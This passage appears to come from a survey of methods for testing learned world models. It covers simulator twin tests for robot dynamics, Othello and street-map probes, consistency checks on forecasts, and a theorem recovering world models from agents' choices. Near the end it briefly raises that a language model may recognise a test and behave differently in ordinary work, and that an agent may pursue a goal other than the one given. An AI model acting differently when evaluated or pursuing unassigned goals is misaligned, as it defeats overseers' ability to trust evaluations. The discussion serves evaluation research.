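A robot's world model also has to predict what happens when the robot pushes on something. Gu and Yan (2026), in *FoLaSim*, explain why watching objects move freely isn't enough to learn this. Take an arm with one joint, a weight of mass m at distance L from the joint, and a motor that applies a torque τ. If θ is the angle from hanging straight down, then

mL² × angular acceleration = −mgL sin θ + τ

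With the motor off, the mass m cancels, so a light arm and a heavy arm swing identically, but the same motor torque accelerates the lighter arm more. When an arm 1 metre long is hanging straight down, a torque of 2 newton-metres (N·m) gives it an angular acceleration of 2 radians per second squared if its mass is 1 kilogram, and 1 radian per second squared if its mass is 2 kilograms.

In any mechanism of this kind, multiplying the inertia, potential energy and friction by the same factor c leaves every free motion unchanged but divides the response to a given force by c. A model could therefore predict all free motion perfectly and still be wrong by any factor about the effect of a push, so a test must include known forces to detect the error.

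Position control creates a second problem. Many robots receive a target position, and a controller adjusts the torque to keep the arm close to it. Heavy and light arms then move almost alike, and the difference appears mainly in the torque. Gu and Yan show that making the controller stiffer reduces the information about the law in the motion but not in the torque record.

### Law twins and form twins

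FoLaSim is a simulator that separates a mechanism's appearance from its dynamics. Two mechanisms are law twins if they have the same dynamics but look different, and form twins if they look the same but have different dynamics.

To make a law twin of a robot, Gu and Yan replace each rigid part with a plain box or ellipsoid. A part affects the dynamics only through ten numbers: its mass, the three coordinates of its centre of mass, and six numbers that describe its resistance to rotation. A box has the same ten numbers if it has the same mass and centre, lies along the part's three natural axes of rotation, and has the right size. Half its length along the first axis must be

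√(3(I₂ + I₃ − I₁) / 2m)

where I₁, I₂ and I₃ are the moments of inertia about the three axes. For 19 robots, the twins matched the originals to within rounding error. Boxes drawn around the original parts, with the correct masses, did not move correctly.

A form twin looks the same as the original but has denser or lighter parts, with the friction scaled to match. When Gu and Yan made a robot dog 1.4 times as dense without changing its controller, it trotted 0.96 metres instead of 1.71 in the same time.

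They score a forecast by its unexplained torque, which is the torque the predicted motion would require minus the torque the motor applied. Suppose the motor applies 2 N·m to the 2-kilogram arm above, and a video model predicts an acceleration of 2 radians per second squared. That motion would require 4 N·m, so 2 N·m are unexplained. The calculation requires the true law and the applied torque, but no recording of the actual motion.

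This can reveal errors that don't show up in the motion. Under position control, a forecast based on the average of several laws stayed within 0.01 radians of the truth but left 0.26 N·m of torque unexplained. A related measure for contact tests whether any possible contact force could explain the motion. When Gu and Yan moved an apple 2 centimetres away from where the robot arm was holding it, all the joint angles were still exact, but no contact force could have held the apple up.

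The method is less sensitive on videos. Calculating acceleration from positions amplifies small reading errors, and at video frame rates without position control, the ordinary trajectory error detected moderate faults more often than the method did. The software also needs the mechanism's geometry to read its pose from the image. World models rarely provide such information. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, found that only 6 of 163 published implementations let a user look up the state of objects or their physical parameters during a run.

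### Four tests of a learned law

Gu and Yan combine the twins into four tests. A wrong model can pass any one of them.

| Test | Requirement | A wrong model that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse | Predict matching motion for law twins | One that predicts no motion at all |
| Adjustment | Change the predicted acceleration by the right amount when the law changes but the appearance doesn't | One that adds the same error to every acceleration |
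| Consistency | Respond to different forces in a way that a single law can explain | One that always uses the average of several laws |
| Anchor | Match the true law for one reference mechanism under known forces | One that has memorised that mechanism |

They prove that a model is correct on all the tested mechanisms and forces if and only if it passes all four tests. The anchor test establishes that the model has the right law for the reference mechanism, the reuse and adjustment tests extend this to the other mechanisms, and the consistency test extends it to other forces. The proof assumes that twins or changes of law connect every mechanism to the reference, that the true laws belong to a class specified in advance, and that the forces in the anchor test are varied enough to identify the law. Real models pass only approximately, and their errors can add up over a long chain of twins.

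### Four video models on unfamiliar mechanisms

Gu and Yan tested four video models, without further training, on simple jointed mechanisms moving in a plane. They measured adjustment as the share of the true change in motion that a model predicted when the density changed. A correct model would score 1, and one that ignored the change would score 0. All four were far from 1, but their videos failed in different ways:

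- LingBot-VA hardly moved the mechanism. Its forecasts for law twins therefore agreed with each other, which looked like successful reuse, but they didn't agree with the true motion.
- BWM also kept the mechanism nearly still, and added robot arms that weren't in the scene.
- Ctrl-World drew an arm across the mechanism and produced no forecast in which the joints stayed intact.
- Cosmos3-Nano moved the mechanism too far, and most of its forecasts showed a mechanism with a broken joint.

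The three models other than Cosmos3-Nano can also take an earlier recording as evidence. A recording of a mechanism that looked the same but followed a different law helped them more than a recording of a different-looking mechanism that followed the same law. Gu and Yan conclude that appearance matters more than physical relevance for these models.

This is weak evidence about whether the models have learned mechanics. The mechanisms look nothing like the robots or everyday scenes in such models' training data, and a model that draws an extra arm over the scene has failed before its physics can be tested. Gu and Yan recommend repeating the tests on robots closer to the training data. The household scenes in *PhysResponse* are a fairer test of ordinary video models, and those models also failed to respond to changed conditions.

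### Training on varied laws

Smaller models that Gu and Yan trained on mechanisms with varied laws did much better. These models received positions instead of images, along with a recording from which to infer the law. Without a recording, their errors were 7 to 34 thousandths of a radian. A recording of a law twin, which looked different, reduced the errors to 2 to 5 thousandths. A recording of the same mechanism under another law helped little. The models also received the mapping between the twins' coordinates, so they didn't have to discover it.

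Recordings of a law twin also improved decisions. When a planner used each model's forecasts to choose among 64 possible torques, these recordings shrank the performance gap between the chosen torque and the best one by a factor of 16 for one model and 170 for another. A recording made under the wrong law led to worse choices than no recording.

Models that had to work from images gained much less. When the training data included varied densities, a recording of the law twin reduced the error by 4.4 per cent, and a recording of the same mechanism under the wrong law increased it by 5.3 per cent. Without that variation, both effects were about 0.5 per cent. Varying the law in training therefore made the network use it only slightly more.

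Accurate forecasts didn't guarantee that a model's predictions followed a single correct law. One recurrent network predicted positions to within 0.0031 radians, but the best single law fitted to some of its forecasts left 0.38 N·m unexplained in others. The same procedure left only 0.0083 N·m unexplained on simulated data, so the network must have combined responses that no single law produces. Another model's forecasts fit a single incorrect law almost perfectly.

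Gu and Yan also trained a model of a six-joint robot arm on simulations with varied masses and motors. Given 18 seconds of recorded motion, it predicted the next movements with an average error of about 0.06 degrees. The error was 0.27 degrees without a recording and 0.48 degrees with a recording from an arm with different properties. The same network trained on only one law did not use the recordings. Conventional physics engines calibrated on the same recordings had about half the error, but took roughly 2,000 to 12,000 times as long to produce a batch of forecasts.

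The trained model also worked on a real arm. Its average error on large movements was 0.23 degrees, compared with 3.06 degrees for assuming that the arm doesn't move. This shows that the model transfers from simulation to reality, but doesn't test whether it can infer a new law there, because it received no recording of the real arm. Inferring the law from positions alone would have been difficult anyway. Attaching a 47-gram wrench changed the joint angles by only 0.33 degrees, three times the effect of a 6-gram block, while its effect on the wrist motor's load was about forty times the block's.

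## Language-model agents and domains with exact rules

A language-model agent reads web pages, runs programs and writes messages until it finishes a task. No equation describes most of what it deals with, so researchers need a substitute for physical laws to check what it has learned. Some use games and maps, whose rules are exact. Others pose physics problems in text, check whether a model's answers agree with one another, or prove what an agent must have learned to succeed.

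### Street maps

In a domain with exact rules, the simplest test of a model is whether its next move is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant of Connect Four to show how weak this test can be. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A model that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

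They therefore compare longer continuations. The current state determines everything that may legally follow, which gives two tests:

- **Compression:** if two sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both.
- **Distinction:** if two sequences lead to different states, the model should allow different continuations, and the differences should be the right ones.

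They applied these tests to transformers trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The map has 4,580 intersections, and each ride consists of an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. One transformer was trained on shortest routes and another on random walks. In the table, precision is the share of the model's differences that are real, and recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces.

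| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear probe finds the current intersection | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Compression, precision | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The tests are a little too strict for the first network. The rules allow any legal turn, but its training data contained only turns on shortest routes, so rejecting other turns was consistent with that data. This does not explain the result for the network trained on random walks, which still had a compression score of only 0.50.

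Vafa and colleagues also forced the networks to take detours by replacing some turns with random legal ones. When they replaced 1 per cent of turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent for the network trained on shortest routes. The training routes average about 38 turns, so roughly a third of routes would contain a detour at that rate. A single detour was therefore usually enough to make this network fail. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time when half the turns were detours. Its map had errors, but it could recover from most unexpected positions.

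A similar test for language models uses puzzles about three people in three seats. "A is in seat 1, B is in seat 2" and "B is in seat 2, C is in seat 3" imply the same arrangement, so the same further statements are possible after either. The compression score measures whether a model recognizes this. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 for compression. The best of the eight models, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, scored 0.53. All eight are now old, and the result mainly shows that a model can solve a puzzle without reliably tracking its state.

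### A board inside a network trained on moves

Most work on exact rules uses Othello, a game in which players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board.

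Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time. Removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data raised the error only to 0.02 per cent, so the network had not simply memorised games. A small neural network probe could tell whether each square was black, white or empty from the activations of the best layer, with an error of 1.7 per cent. The error for linear probes never fell below 20 per cent.

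*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the objection that a nonlinear probe may compute the board itself. The untrained-network control addresses much of this objection, because the same kind of probe had an error of about 25 per cent on a network with random weights. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then found that linear probes could read the board after all. Their probes classified each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white, which raised their accuracy from 75 to 99.6 per cent.

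Both groups then changed the encoded board. Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of one disc by adding the probe's direction to the activations, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had an average of 0.10 wrong or missing moves, versus 2.72 when the activations were left alone. Li and colleagues' method, which adjusts the activations until the nonlinear probe's output matches the new board, gave 0.12.

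These interventions are stronger evidence than most of those on physical quantities because the rules of Othello determine the legal moves on any arrangement of discs, whereas overwriting a pendulum's energy creates a contradictory state with no right answer. The Othello edits worked even on boards that no legal game can reach.

The encoded board explains only part of what the network does. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as working out the board first and the legal moves second. If it always did so, the complete board should be readable at an earlier layer than the moves. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found that the moves were readable first. A simpler rule may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and many of those are legal moves. But editing the encoded board still changed the predictions correctly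 in late positions, so the network may use both methods.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the finding to seven kinds of language model trained on Othello. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy, without labelled examples. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for the rules as well as the board. Linear probes on Othello-GPT could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and could separate the illegal moves into those onto occupied squares, those that trap no opposing discs and those made out of turn.

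Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no labels and measures how much the activations change from one turn to the next. Given one illegal and one legal move, it ranked the illegal one as more suspicious 68 per cent of the time. Using the best of eight sparse autoencoders raised this to about 75 per cent. An illegal move also makes the game unlike anything in the training data, so the detector may be responding to unfamiliarity rather than to a broken rule. Cao and colleagues leave causal tests to future work.

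### Fine-tuning tells a different story

Vafa and colleagues applied their inductive bias probe to Othello and a simpler "lattice" world, as well as to planetary orbits. In the lattice, a marker starts at the left end of a row of up to five positions and moves left, moves right or stays. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at the second position, so a network that tracks position should treat them alike.

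As with the orbits, they fine-tuned copies of the network on 100 datasets of 100 examples, but here each dataset gave every state a random label of 0 or 1. One score measures whether the copies give the same answer to sequences that end in the same state. The other measures whether they distinguish between states, meaning that they don't consistently give the same answer to sequences that end in different ones. A perfect network scores 1 on both. The table compares networks pretrained to predict the next move with untrained networks of the same design.

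| Network and task | Respecting states: untrained / pretrained | Distinguishing states: untrained / pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, five-position lattice | 0.268 / 0.483 | 0.742 / 0.677 |
| Transformer, Othello | 0.708 / 0.703 | 0.843 / 0.624 |
| RNN, Othello | 0.228 / 0.632 | 0.990 / 0.797 |
| LSTM, Othello | 0.438 / 0.563 | 0.681 / 0.610 |
| Mamba, Othello | 0.303 / 0.682 | 0.929 / 0.728 |
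| Mamba-2, Othello | 0.468 / 0.653 | 0.896 / 0.694 |

The two scores trade off, because a network that gives almost the same answer to every input scores well on respecting states and badly on distinguishing them. Pretraining the Othello transformer on 20 million games left the first score unchanged and lowered the second, so by this measure the network did not improve.

Part of the explanation is that different boards can have the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.458 at distinguishing different boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 when the legal moves differed. All five designs showed this gap in both the lattice and Othello. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the networks often predicted a wrong board that still had the right legal moves.

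Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trace this to the training signal. The network gets a direct signal to encode a square that affects which moves are legal next, because encoding it improves the next prediction. For other squares, the signals are only indirect. Encoding such a square may help with later predictions, or the network may encode it because it applies the same weights at every move and the square matters at some other point in the game. Rofin and colleagues repeated a training run and added up how much each signal contributed to the encoding of each square. The total was between 12.1 and 19.1 for squares that mattered to the next move and between 4.4 and 10.1 for the others (95 per cent intervals). Probes were also more accurate on the squares that mattered to the next move.

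But the probe's scores are a poor guide to what pretraining achieved. Vafa and colleagues also trained the networks to predict whether black or white had more discs, which depends on the whole board. Pretraining raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.4 to 95.6 per cent and improved every other design too. They report that networks with better scores transfer better to such tasks, but they give the correlations without their signs. Recalculated from their published numbers, the correlations with accuracy are −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96 for the three tasks, so the networks with better combined scores did worse. Much of the −0.96 correlation is due to an untrained RNN with an extreme score.

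The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 500 labelled examples instead of 10, the transformer's score for respecting states fell from 0.862 to 0.578, while its score for distinguishing them rose from 0.363 to 0.853.

The evidence on Othello therefore resembles the evidence on orbits. In both cases, probes find the state, but fine-tuning on a few arbitrary labels doesn't reliably use that state. In Othello, interventions also show that the network uses the state to choose moves. Results on the compression and distinction tests also depended on the training games. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well, while a version trained on championship games failed to group most openings that lead to the same board.

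### Newton's law in a prompt

A language model can recite Newton's law of gravitation because the formula appears often in its training text, and reciting it requires no calculation with masses or distances. To show that a model uses the law, researchers need a problem whose answer depends on distance as the law requires, preferably one that doesn't mention the law.

Vafa and colleagues gave three language models a planet's positions and a few unexplained force values. In one prompt, the sun is at the origin, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) and the force, labelled only "outcome", is 0.00002908. Multiplying this force by the squared distance from the sun, 728.3, gives 0.0212. Because the masses don't change, the inverse-square law makes this product the same everywhere on the orbit. At the last listed position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is 656.5, so the outcome should be 0.0212/656.5,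 or about 0.0000323.

One labelled point is therefore enough for a model that recognises the outcome as a gravitational force. Symbolic regression on the models' mostly poor predictions gave simpler formulas than it had for the orbit-trained transformer, but not the right law. The models may have failed to recognise the quantity, to apply the law, or to do the arithmetic for 450 positions. Telling them that the outcomes were forces, or letting them write a program for the arithmetic, would separate these causes. Current models may do better than these did.

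Song, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, examined a language model's activations while it forecast a physical system. They gave Qwen3-14B the positions of three masses joined by springs, written as digits. The model had to predict the third mass's next positions and received the true positions of the other two at each step. As the history grew from 32 to 512 steps, its forecasts improved and some of its activations correlated more strongly with the system's energy. The correlations were strongest in the middle layers.

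As a control, Song and colleagues correlated the activations with random numbers on the same scale as the energy, and found only weak correlations. This control may be too weak. Total energy is constant along each trajectory, and they used 20 trajectories with successful forecasts, so there were only 20 independent energies. Each layer of the model has about 5,000 activations at each position in the text, and with so few independent energies, some of these activations could reach a correlation of 0.7 by chance. The random numbers should also stay constant along each trajectory, because random numbers that change at every step would produce much smaller chance correlations. Kinetic and potential energy vary over time, so their correlations with the activations are less likely to be due to chance.

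Song and colleagues also used gradients to estimate how much each activation affected the predicted digits. In successful forecasts, activations that correlated more strongly with energy tended to have more influence. The pattern did not appear for position, which the model can copy from the prompt, or in failed forecasts. But most failed forecasts had collapsed to a nearly constant output, which makes them an unusual comparison group. A gradient estimates the effect of a tiny change in one activation. Song and colleagues did not alter the encoded energy to see whether the forecast changed as the law requires.

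### Checks that need no known answer

Many questions put to an agent have no known right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) therefore tests whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. A chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent boards. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would improve and then worsen, which is impossible. A model acting as a judge granted a defendant bail only after a felony was added to the defendant's criminal record.

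The axioms of probability work in the same way. Suppose a model gives a 40 per cent chance that a law will pass by June and a 35 per cent chance that it will pass by December. A law that passes by June has also passed by December, so the second number can't be lower. A bettor who treated these probabilities as fair prices would pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays 1 dollar if the law passes by June, and would sell a similar ticket for December for 35 cents. The bettor would lose 5 cents on these trades and could not win it back. If the law passes by June, the two payouts cancel out. If it passes between July and December, the bettor owes another dollar. If it doesn't pass by December, neither ticket pays.

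The contradiction also puts a lower bound on the model's error. Any consistent pair of probabilities must differ from the model's by at least 5 percentage points in total, so at least one forecast is off by 2.5 points or more. The check doesn't show which one, and it can't detect forecasts that are wrong but consistent with each other. A model that answers 10 per cent to both questions passes the check, even if the law is almost certain to be enacted. The conservation tests had the same weakness, since a spring with the wrong stiffness still conserves energy.

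Rewording a question is the counterpart of rotating a physical system or testing a robot model on a law twin. The facts haven't changed, so the answer shouldn't either. This symmetry is only approximate because the new wording can give information about who is asking or what they expect. The bail example also depends on a legal principle rather than on logic. Researchers need to ask the paired questions in separate sessions, because a model that sees both can make its answers agree without changing how it would answer each one alone.

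### What success at many goals implies

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent that succeeds at enough multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. They also prove that an observer can recover this model from the actions the agent chooses for different goals.

Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.7. An agent pulls one of two levers and then presses the button ten times. It succeeds if it pulled the left lever and the door opens at most k times, or if it pulled the right lever and the door opens more than k times. For k = 6, the door opens at most six times with probability 0.35, so a good agent pulls the right lever. For k = 7, the door opens at most seven times with probability 0.62, so it pulls the left. The switch at seven out of ten shows that the agent's choices depend on a probability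 of about 0.7. If the door opened half the time, a good agent would switch at k = 5.

The theorem makes several assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can observe them fully, and it can get from any state to any other. The probabilities don't change over time, and the agent has at least two actions and doesn't act randomly. For every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error of the recovered probability is then at most

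√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, this limit is about 0.07. Reducing it tenfold requires goals about a hundred times as long. For an event with a probability of one in a thousand, the limit is about 0.005, or five times the probability. An agent can therefore meet the standard without having learned about rare failures. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs no model.

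Real agents fail completely at some goals, which violates the assumption about success. The agents of Richens and colleagues did too, in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly or see only part of their environment, and reduces the number of goals an agent needs to master.

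Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, examine one step at a time, such as logging in to a website, because a single step can decide whether a whole task succeeds. For P = 0.7, δ = 0.05 and n = 20, their limit on the error is 0.04, while the original formula gives 0.15. But their procedure for certifying a step takes the true probability as an input and checks whether the agent's behaviour fits it. For an unfamiliar website, someone would have to measure that probability first.

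The theorem is about the agent's choices, not its activations, so it leaves open what form the model takes inside the agent. An enormous table listing the best action for every goal would satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues note that it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. Two agents that behave identically yield the same recovered model, even if they compute their actions differently.

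### Where the substitutes stop working

Every test based on exact rules needs a list of possible states. Even in Othello, where everyone can see the board, linear probes did badly until researchers described the discs from the player's point of view. For an agent that negotiates a contract or handles a complaint, the relevant state includes what other people want and believe, and nobody has a complete list of the variables.

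The rules in such settings also have exceptions. Meteorologists can test a model against approximate balances because they can calculate how large the departures should be. They have no equivalent in an office, where nobody can calculate how often people should depart from a procedure, so a model that departs from it may be wrong or may have learned how the office actually works.

A language model covers many domains, so a probe may fail because it targets the wrong domain's variables. *MetaOthello* (2026) provides a controlled way to study this problem through a family of games on the same board, each with its own starting position and rules for legal moves and board updates. Researchers can therefore study several sets of rules in one transformer. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) offers a harder exact test, with ten million chess games in which the moves determine the position. Both are far simpler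 than the mixture of domains in a general language model.

Language models may also recognise a test. Unlike a network trained only on orbits, a language model may have training data that includes descriptions of Othello-GPT, the inverse-square law and published consistency checks. It could give the expected answer in a familiar test and behave differently in ordinary work. Testing with newly invented rules reduces this risk, though an artificial task may still look like a test.

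Posner and colleagues acknowledge that some domains may have no general law, only local mechanisms. No conservation law covers people, institutions or an agent's own goals. The theorem on agents doesn't provide a substitute, because recovering a model of the environment from an agent's choices requires knowing its goal, and inferring its goal from those choices requires a model of the environment. If researchers doubt that an agent is pursuing the goal they gave it, they can't tell from its choices alone whether it has a wrong model of the world or a different goal.
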